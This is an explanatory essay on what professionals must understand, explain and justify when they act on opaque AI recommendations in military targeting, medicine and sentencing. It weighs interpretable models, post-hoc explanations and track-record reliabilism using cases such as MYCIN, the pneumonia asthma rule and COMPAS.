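# What experts must understand and explain when they rely on opaque AI recommendations

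## Opaque recommendations and what could be asked of the expert who uses them

A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, leaving a person to decide. Armed forces use such systems to nominate targets, hospitals use them to flag patients in danger, and public offices use them to sort applications. Many of the newer ones are opaque systems, or black boxes, which means that users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what a professional must understand, explain and justify before acting on an opaque recommendation. Many people already work with such systems. According to a Pentagon official, more than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System, a single US platform that combines intelligence data and supports targeting (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel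 use Maven Smart System*).

In an invented case, an intelligence officer on night duty at a headquarters receives a nomination that identifies a warehouse at the edge of a town as a weapons store, with a confidence score of 0.87. The software drew on drone footage, intercepted signals and records of vehicle movements, but it gives no reasons for the nomination. She has eight minutes to reject it or pass it to the commander who can order a strike. Passing on a mistaken nomination could lead to the deaths of people with no part in the war, but if she rejects a correct one, the weapons may be gone by morning. The score could mean that about 87 of every hundred nominations with that score turn out to be right, but only if someone has compared scores with results. Without that comparison, the score only ranks one building above another.

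A hospital doctor is in much the same position when an alert rates her patient at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends immediate antibiotics, although the patient looks well. She too has little time, sees a score but no reasons for it, and is responsible for the decision.

### Decision support, from written rules to trained models

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) lists three things that decision support systems can do: describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what may happen next, and recommend an action. Some systems do only one of these. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so a false identification can lead directly to an attack. With decision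 support, a false identification does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so what that person knows matters a great deal.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of an opaque recognition system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a human has to decide what happens next, she can look at the video, see that he carries no weapon, and go no further. If the same system is built into an autonomous weapon operating out of radio range, there may be nobody who can stop it. Whether a human makes the decision can depend on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

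The word "support" can also mislead, because a system that ranks targets determines which buildings the officer never looks at. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) use the term in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* because it is widely used, but they do not assume that the systems help the people who use them.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support to the 1970s, when the systems relied on intricate decision trees. The best-documented early example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. Researchers at Stanford built it from if-then rules acquired from medical experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how it explained its reasoning. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The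 consultation had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there was strong evidence, weighted at 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. Typing HOW showed the grounds for each earlier finding, which in one instance was an answer the doctor had typed in.

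The demand for explanation is older than today's opaque systems. MYCIN was not opaque in the way a neural network is, but its makers still thought it had to explain itself. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984) reports that explanations helped the builders find faults in the program, taught its users something and made doctors readier to accept it. It adds that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they have to understand why a piece of advice is appropriate before they act on it. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable system.

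A system's rules can be readable and still not explain its advice. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why MYCIN's tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. The rule simply kept the antibiotic from young children, but a doctor could read every word of it without learning the medical reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. MYCIN's developers later counted the lack of this "support knowledge", which explains why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions, among the main causes of the system's poor explanations.

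In machine learning, developers show a model many examples instead of writing its rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit. Nadibaidze and colleagues contrast this with older military software, using the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network can be just as consistent if its weights stay fixed. The more important difference is that an engineer can point to the range formula and defend it, whereas nobody wrote down how the network gets from a warehouse to 0.87.

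Lavender, a system of the Israel Defense Forces, is an example from military targeting. Drawing on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Wood and colleagues report that it combined patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flagged those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Language models have since widened the range of inputs and outputs such software can handle. *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes models that read free-text notes, summarise a patient's history and propose diagnoses, none of which rule-based systems could do with ordinary medical prose. Language models also write fluently, so they can give a doctor or officer reasons when asked.

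### Where opacity comes from

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person and the time. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same software can be opaque to the officer and clear to the engineer who built it. Given six months, a laboratory might work out much of what went into the score, but that would not help someone who has only eight minutes.

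In a 2016 paper that later writers still use, Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its source. One source is deliberate secrecy, where a company guards its design or a state classifies it above the officer's clearance. Another is the user's lack of training, as when the officer has the documentation on her desk but has never studied statistics. The last is the size and complexity of the model. A contract or a clearance can lift secrecy, and a course can supply training, but neither enables a person to read through billions of interacting weights.

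Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, draws a similar distinction from the perspective of the people affected. Opacity is "shallow" when the bank or ministry running a system could find out the reasons for an output but does not share them. It is "standard" when the experts do not know the reasons either, and "deep" when they could not find them out even with their best efforts.

Wood and Rebera describe the last of these contrasts as one between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when someone with enough time and skill could understand it, but it has too many connections for that to be feasible, or developers retrain it before anyone finishes examining it. It is opaque in principle when no human could understand it, for instance because its layers represent nothing that people can identify. They hold that nearly all systems trained on large datasets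 are opaque in both ways.

That claim is stronger than their reasons for it. One reason they give for opacity in principle is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, but that could change. Zednik reads Humphreys's notion of "essential" opacity as practical, dependent on limits of time, money and computing power, so that better techniques reduce what is impossible to know. If targeting software is opaque only in practice, an army could reasonably wait for better tools or pay for them, but if it is opaque in principle, the army has to decide whether to use it without them.

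Inspecting a finished model would still not explain how it learned what it did. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a model's predictions from the opacity of the process that produced the model. Designers may not understand how the network learned even though they have full access to that process.

### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and trust

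Developers have two technical responses to an opaque model. They can instead build an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. For the officer, this might be a table that assigns set numbers of points for military vehicles and guarded gates, with a nomination when the total passes a threshold. Or they can keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. One technique that Zednik examines fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single case and shows which inputs mattered there. Another colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

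When a recommendation comes from the points table, the calculation itself is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is produced separately and can be wrong about how the recommendation was reached. If a language model recommends striking the warehouse and then writes a paragraph on why, the paragraph may or may not match the process that produced the recommendation, and the quality of the writing is not evidence either way.

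Talk of "trusting" such systems tends to blur a further distinction, between reliance and trust. Reliance is acting on a recommendation, whatever one feels about the system. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical literature and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment from whoever is trusted. A patient whose doctor lied to her has been betrayed and may demand an apology, while a driver whose car fails on a cold morning is merely disappointed. Philosophers dispute whether the extra factor could ever apply to software, and the attitudes people do form towards machines are a separate subject. The officer can make her decision without settling either matter. She may distrust the software and pass the nomination on because her shift is overloaded, or admire the software and reject this particular warehouse.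 Her superiors want appropriate reliance from her, which means following the recommendations that are right and rejecting those that are wrong.

### Four requirements

People in this debate make four different demands of the expert, and those who say a user must "understand" the AI often mean more than one of them at once.

Model understanding requires the expert to understand how the system works in general. Suppose the officer's software is the points table and she knows it by heart. The screen shows only the total, so she cannot tell which items the warehouse scored on. Cloud hides the site from the drone, she has no other source, and nobody has compared the table's nominations with what soldiers later found in this region. She understands the model but cannot meet any of the other demands.

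Output explanation is the more local requirement that the expert be able to say why the system gave a particular recommendation. A neural network might replace the table, with an accurate note attached to the nomination saying that the score is high because lorries call after midnight and the roof resembles those of earlier weapons stores. She could then explain the output, even though she doesn't understand the network in general and it has no test record. But she would still have no good grounds for a strike, since bakeries, for example, also take deliveries after midnight. As Müller remarks, people who ask "why?" about an automated decision want a justification, and a list of causes may not contain one.

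The officer has independent reasons if she can justify her decision on grounds other than the system's recommendation. Suppose an informant was inside the warehouse yesterday and described crates of rockets, and the footage shows men unloading them. She could defend the nomination even if the software had never run. Her case would be no weaker if the system had no explanation or track record and, for all she knew, was worthless.

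Warranted reliance requires her to be able to show good evidence that the system is right often enough in cases like this one. Suppose investigators followed up 1,000 earlier nominations from the same province and sensors, all with scores near 0.87, and confirmed 930 of them. That record is good evidence, and she can produce it on request. But everything she can say about this warehouse would apply equally to the 70 buildings where the software was wrong. Durán and Formanek (2019) give the philosophical background in *Grounds for trust*. They define a process as opaque to people who cannot survey every step of its justification, and they look to the reliability of the process for grounds to believe its results anyway.

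In ordinary use, the four overlap more than these cases suggest. A points table that shows its items provides both model understanding and output explanation. An explanation that directs the officer to a stretch of footage may lead her to reasons of her own. But although MYCIN had readable rules and could show which ones it had used, a doctor still needed some pharmacology to justify following its rule about tetracycline.

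Different people also have to meet these requirements at different times. Testers can establish warranted reliance months before the night shift begins, and an army can teach model understanding in a classroom. The officer has to find independent reasons herself for each nomination, within her eight minutes. An army that requires independent reasons will process fewer targets, which some would consider an advantage.

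### Who is owed an explanation

People other than the officer also have a claim to an explanation, and an explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another. Zednik borrows a classification of the people around a machine-learning system and illustrates it with software that scores loan applications. The teller who types in the data needs to know what the fields mean. The back-office employee who decides on the loan is the "executor", the applicant is the "decision-subject", and the regulator or auditor is an "examiner". Engineers need access to the model's inner variables to repair it, but those variables would be of no use to the applicant.

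Here the executors are the officer and, after her, the commander. On Müller's account, they need the means to explain their own decisions more than they need a machine that explains its reasoning. He adds that the standard people apply varies with the stakes and is strictest in legal decisions and where safety is critical.

A refused borrower can ask the bank for reasons, and a patient can ask her doctor before taking any medicine. People in or near the warehouse can't ask the officer for reasons before a strike, and any explanation their families receive will come later, probably from someone else. In war, much of the burden of asking therefore falls on a later reviewer, an investigator or a court, who asks whether the officer acted reasonably on the information she had. The reviewer has months instead of minutes and can call on engineers, but needs records of the inputs, the score, what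 the officer opened on her screen, and the exact version of the model running that night. If the developers have since retrained the model and kept no copy of that version, the investigator may never learn why the warehouse scored 0.87.

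## The case for allowing only models the expert can understand

An army could spare the investigator this problem by using only software whose scores anyone can recalculate. If a points table had given the warehouse 14 points, an investigator with the inputs and the table could redo the sum years later. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for requiring such models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had courts and hospitals in mind.

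Rudin proposes a narrower rule than her paper's title suggests. For certain high-stakes decisions, no one could deploy an opaque model if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. Rudin accepts that some task might need an opaque model, but she had not yet found one in her work on health care, criminal justice, power grids and lending.

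### Explanations that do not match the model

Rudin describes most post-hoc explanations as coming from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. She argues that a perfect imitation would equal the original and make it unnecessary, so the two must differ somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient belongs to.

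Even if a simple model matched every output of an opaque one, it might rely on different factors. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks they were wrong. COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. The journalists' model would then have predicted the scores well while using a factor that COMPAS did not use.

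Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, but they don't show how the network used those parts. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The argument from imperfect imitation is weaker than it seems, because a one-page summary of a trial can omit nearly everything and still contain nothing false. But a reader can't judge the summary's accuracy without the trial record, and the user of a post-hoc explanation likewise can't judge its accuracy without examining the model. The COMPAS example is stronger evidence against post-hoc explanations, because comparing the two models' outputs would not have revealed the fault.

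### The asthma rule

Rudin's next premise is that errors in an opaque model are hard to find. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

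Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the records correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive.

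The network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried more about similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed, so they decided against using the network on patients.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on pneumonia records. It calculates risk as a sum of separate contributions:

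score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve or a step that a doctor can see on a graph. The version they used also allows terms for some pairs of features. Asthma lowered the score again, but this time a doctor could see the term and change it.

Testing the model on further records from the same hospitals would not have caught this error, because the asthma rule was accurate for patients who received those hospitals' usual treatment. The rule would have become dangerous only once the model changed that treatment. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a good test record alone. But readability alone did not expose the error either. The rule stood out because every doctor knows about asthma, and an equally misleading pattern in some obscure blood value might have gone unnoticed.

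Rudin also points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, which staff type in by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, and a judge who sees only the score can't detect it. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they should.

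The officer could face the same difficulty if she learned from a colleague that a bakery rents the warehouse. With the points table, she could see that lorries at night contributed five of the 14 points and subtract them. If she had only a score of 0.87, she wouldn't know whether the model had relied on the lorries, so she couldn't tell how much to lower it.

### Why an accurate interpretable model might exist

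The case for interpretable models would be much weaker if they were far less accurate than opaque ones. Rudin calls the belief that interpretability must reduce accuracy a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. The complete model predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and predicts no arrest otherwise. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

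An algorithm called CORELS found those rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ sets the penalty for each added rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches are hard to compute, and interpretable models also take more expert time to build. Rudin thinks the extra effort is justified when the alternative is a flawed model in a courtroom. Commercial incentives discourage such models, since no company can charge much for three short rules.

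Her reason for expecting such models in many fields is what she calls the Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If L(f) is the error of a model f and L* is the error of the best one available, the set contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where ε is a small margin. Limited data often fail to single out one best model. Neural networks, collections of decision trees and simple formulas frequently reach nearly the same accuracy by different routes. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a model that people can read.

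How likely a simple model is to perform about as well as an opaque one depends on the task. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends on many things that no database records, so even the best model predicts it only moderately well, and a simple one can come close. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains enough information to tell whether it shows a tank or a lorry, but no short formula over its pixels can tell the two apart.

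Large Rashomon sets also create a problem for interpretable models. If many models fit the data equally well, the expert is reading only one of them, and another might give age or blood pressure a different role. The model's curves show exactly how it calculates its predictions, but they don't establish why patients die.

### Robbins on improper considerations

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, reaches a stricter conclusion than Rudin without claiming that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones. He accepts that there is a tradeoff between AI's power and its explainability. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance. In his view, decisions that can harm people, including by violating their rights,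 need an explanation.

The explanation has to let a responsible person check for improper considerations. A lender should be able to find out whether software rejected an applicant because of her race, and overrule it if so. Robbins argues that a good record can't replace this check. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept that leaving it there must have been right because she is the best.

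He then raises a dilemma, the "catch" of his title. To check the software's reasons, a person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But someone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should make no decision that requires an explanation, such as those about loans, sentencing and weapons targeting. He would still allow ordinary automation with written rules. He would also allow opaque models to play games, flag suspicious card payments for the customer to confirm, detect signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls, and pick out moles for biopsy.

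The dilemma is incomplete because a lender may know that income and debt are proper considerations without knowing how much weight each should carry. People can choose the considerations and use machine learning to set the weights. In Rudin's scoring systems, for example, an algorithm selects whole-number points between −10 and 10 for features that a person can inspect. A reviewer can also recognise race as an improper reason without having a full list of proper ones.

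Robbins's list of permitted uses is also open to doubt. He holds that the cardiac arrest software can't cause harm, because if it misses an arrest, the call goes as it would have without the software. In a footnote he reports a colleague's worry that operators may come to assume there is no arrest unless the software reports one. The same worry applies to software that assesses moles, since a mole it classifies as harmless may never be biopsied. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, would count every decision that substantially affects people's welfare as ethically significant, including decisions about food production, but is more willing than Robbins to allow opaque AI in such decisions.

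### The argument applied to targeting

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, makes the military case in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to verify targets. Sullivan argues that each duty calls for human judgement about reasons. He writes that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the software weighed that information.

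He worries most about weighing harm against advantage. The value of destroying a weapons store changes with the campaign plan, sometimes within hours. If a software recommendation relies on an estimate of that value, a commander who can't see the estimate can't tell when it is out of date.

Sullivan thinks governments have lost interest in the problem. NATO's revised AI strategy sets no specific goals for explainability. The US-led declaration on military AI of November 2023 calls for auditable data and methods but does not mention explaining a system's recommendations.

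Sullivan's argument is weaker against software that only nominates targets. The officer can try to verify the warehouse from footage or an informant without knowing why the software nominated it, although eight minutes may not be enough time. Sullivan's remedy is also less strict than Rudin's, because a supplier could meet his demand for explainable AI by adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model. If Rudin is right about such explanations, commanders could not depend on them. Giving commanders what Sullivan wants would require interpretable targeting software that is accurate enough to use.

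### Accuracy on tables, images and text

Most recent comparisons use data in tables. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. They scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen person who had had a heart attack above a randomly chosen person who had not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An explainable boosting machine, a modern relative of the additive model in the pneumonia study, scored 0.843. The best opaque model scored 0.844, and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 0.8405.

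Those figures come from data that leaves out two answers, which mostly reflect an earlier heart diagnosis. Leaving them out lowered every model's figure by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. Rudin reports a similar result from predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1%. Readable results helped her team find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

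Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that, at a single threshold, the interpretable model detected 75% of women's heart attacks and 89% of men's. As with the asthma rule, they could see the source of the problem in the model and edit it. Sex acted through age, general health and smoking, and they cut the gap to about one percentage point by editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex. But standard corrections that don't require reading the model worked just as well on XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees, so the team could have closed the gap without knowing where it came from.

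*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence that additive models give up little accuracy. Its own study compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, though only with one another. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as sepsis or no sepsis. A hospital that finds one interpretable model inadequate should therefore try others before buying an opaque one.

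The best opaque models have since improved, however. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks that, after training on many tables, can make predictions about a new one without further training. Bin Tareaf and colleagues included two early examples. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks models on 51 datasets using the Elo system from chess. In the October 2026 ranking, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, the foundation model TabFM has 1,781 points and LightGBM, a leading method from the same family as XGBoost, has 1,410. That gap implies that TabFM would win on about 89% of datasets. On average, LightGBM also fell 17% short of the best method on each dataset, while TabFM fell 6.6% short. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a rival model with a still higher score of 1,866.

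So an interpretable model that ties with boosted trees, as in the heart study, may no longer tie with the best opaque model. The heart study covered one very large and noisy survey, where a more sophisticated model may have had little room to improve. TabArena tests models on cases drawn at random from the same data as the training cases, which is an easier test than a war or a new hospital would be. An army can't tell from either result how models will perform on its own data, which is a good reason to adopt Rudin's weaker proposal and make suppliers report both figures.

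Some researchers are trying to build neural networks that people can understand. The network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) aims to base predictions on particular past cases that the user can see, so a doctor could compare those cases with her patient.

It is unclear what an interpretable model for images would be. Rudin's best candidate is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it was trained on. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of earlier clay-coloured sparrows, and these similarities determine the label. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. But what counts as similar still depends on deep layers that nobody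 can interpret, so the user gets an explanation of the output without understanding the model.

No model that a person can follow from input to output comes close to what language models do with text such as a patient's notes or an intercepted conversation. Developers can make the last step readable by having a language model extract facts from the notes and a points table add them up. The officer's table would also need a person or a network to recognise the military vehicles in the footage first. If a network does this, the opacity moves to that earlier step. She still gains something, because she can look at the footage to check whether the vehicle is there, but she can't check a figure of 0.87 that way.

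### The defence of post-hoc explanations

If people are going to use opaque models for images and text, it matters whether added explanations are useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend such explanations while accepting that they only approximate what the model does. Doctors' accounts of how they reached a diagnosis often don't match their actual reasoning, but colleagues still rely on them. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Similarly, a rough explanation may help a doctor predict how a recommendation would change if the patient's results were different. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations helped users, but acknowledge others in which they had no effect or made things worse.

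An inexact explanation can still be useful, as Rudin partly concedes. She describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on images from a certain kind of machine. Even a post-hoc explanation, she writes, would have revealed this. A rough highlight over the word is enough to make a radiologist suspicious, and engineers can then cover the word and see whether the output changes. Explanations that prompt this sort of check can be wrong fairly often and still help.

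Post-hoc explanations are much less useful as reassurance. Robbins wants someone to be able to rule out improper considerations, which requires an explanation that omits nothing important. An explanation of a refused loan may list income and debt even though the model also used the applicant's postcode as a stand-in for race. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite studies in which post-hoc methods could miss false correlations and produced plausible explanations for untrained networks.

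The comparison with doctors doesn't remove this problem. Colleagues can question a doctor further, compare her reasons with what she did last month, and hold her to them next time, but a post-hoc explanation doesn't constrain the model's later recommendations. Hatherley and colleagues nearly make this point in a footnote about a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money when he really fears for his own position. His stated reason may be a good one, but it doesn't help predict what he will do once the money is available.

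They also argue that post-hoc explanations can help doctors justify their decisions if hospitals combine them with "institutional explanations", meaning information about who built the system, how they designed it and why anyone should trust them. Hospitals can also add evidence that the system is reliable. Most of the justification then comes from the background information and the evidence. A doctor could cite these just as well without the post-hoc explanation, and she would then be claiming warranted reliance.

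Rudin's mandate still holds, because nothing in the defence favours an opaque model with an added explanation over an equally accurate interpretable one. A hospital choosing a sepsis alert that works from temperature, pulse and blood results has good reason to demand a comparison of the two kinds of model before it buys. But the mandate doesn't apply where the opaque model is clearly better, as it usually is with images and text, and the faults of post-hoc explanations are not enough to justify a ban there. Robbins would still forbid the opaque model wherever the decision needs an explanation. If the opaque sepsis alert were the more accurate one, his rule would mean missing more cases of sepsis so that doctors could check the reasons behind the alerts.

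## The case that a proven track record is enough

Robbins accepts those missed cases in order to be able to check reasons. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this trade-off isn't worth it. He called a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", and pointed out that doctors already rely on a great deal that they can't explain.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

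London thinks medicine rarely works like structural engineering, though people who want explanations from medical software expect it to. A structural engineer knows the loads and materials, so she can explain why a bridge stands and calculate how a different design would behave. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London cites Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only theory.

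Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

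London adds that a doctor's judgement is often opaque. Her patients tend to be older or sicker than the people in the trials, so she adjusts for this, and she may not be able to explain how. An equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. A hospital can at least measure and improve a program's error rate.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it first seems. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, so it measures what happens when doctors act. The usual test of a prediction model only checks its outputs against past records, and would have missed the asthma error for that reason. To account for this, London wants hospitals to test such systems against usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Regulators would approve a system only for named tasks, as they approve a drug for named conditions, and audits would follow.

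London thinks the mistake in the asthma case would have been to use a prediction of deaths under the usual care to decide who needed that care. His remedy is to use a model only for the task on which people have tested it. He thinks readable models can make the mistake more likely, because readers take the variables in them for causes. A doctor may learn that a model links a negative cocaine test with a return to hospital, but that doesn't tell her how to prevent a return.

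The remedy depends on someone noticing that the two tasks differ, as the pneumonia researchers did thanks to a readable rule. A trial would also have exposed the problem, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and recording how many died.

### What an explanation requirement can cost

Suppose a hospital tries two sepsis alerts on the same 1,000 patients. The readable one is wrong about 80 patients and the opaque one about 50. A rule that permits only the readable alert then results in 30 extra errors per 1,000 patients, or 600 a year in a hospital that assesses 20,000 patients annually.

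Those totals can mislead because they combine missed infections with false alarms. The readable alert's 80 errors might be 20 missed infections and 60 false alarms, while the opaque alert's 50 might be 35 missed infections and 15 false alarms. The readable alert would then miss 15 fewer infections per 1,000 patients but would raise 45 more false alarms. Many doctors would choose the readable alert because untreated sepsis can kill within days.

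The number of errors left after a doctor's review also matters. If doctors catch only five of the opaque alert's 50 errors, 45 remain. For the readable alert to do better, doctors would have to catch more than 35 of its 80 errors without overruling too many correct outputs. Experiments would need to test whether readable models help doctors that much.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that favoring interpretability over accuracy is a prejudice. They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and that designers should take this into account. An accurate system does little good if doctors ignore its alerts. But a hospital could also show reluctant doctors the test results, and their preference alone doesn't show that patients do better with interpretable systems.

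London's argument applies only when one system is more accurate than the other. If both alerts made 50 errors, choosing the readable one would do patients no extra harm, so the argument does not refute Rudin's narrower rule.

### Computational reliabilism

London defends reliance on opaque systems in medicine, where causal knowledge is patchy. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has a more general theory called computational reliabilism. He developed it with Nico Formanek for computer simulations and later applied it to medicine with Karin Jongsma. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 proposal that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina.

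*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defines the view for algorithms as the claim that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or accurate enough for the purpose, most of the time. This requires people to design, build and maintain the system in line with "reliability indicators", which are methods, measurements and practices that don't require anyone to follow the computation.

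Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the example of an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system producing it is reliable. The formal statement they use compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given that an unreliable process was lucky so far)

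Ten correct doses in a row could come from either process. Durán therefore treats reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases. A good record is evidence of that tendency, but he wants other evidence as well.

Durán and Jongsma also explain why they don't base their case for trusting an algorithm on looking inside it. Like Rudin, they point out that a post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second algorithm, which the user would also need grounds for trusting. They would still count such explanations as one indicator among several. The objection about a second algorithm doesn't apply to interpretable models, which don't need one. Durán and Jongsma mainly suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but this assumes that such models perform worse, which Rudin disputes.

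### The indicators, applied to the warehouse

Durán and Formanek originally listed four indicators. Verification and validation check a system's calculations against known solutions and its outputs against real data. Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects the core of a model or an accident of how people built it. The other two are expert knowledge and a history of successful and failed implementations. Durán has since sorted a longer list into three types, which *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives in nearly the same words as the 2026 chapter.

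"Technical performance of algorithms" covers how developers collect data, choose a design, test the system, handle errors and maintain it. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses while showing operators cryptic error messages. In the officer's case, this category includes the 930 confirmed nominations out of 1,000, whether testers tried footage from other provinces, and what the software does when the feed of intercepted signals drops out. If it silently treats missing signals as an absence of radio traffic, its scores could be wrong on the nights when the feed fails.

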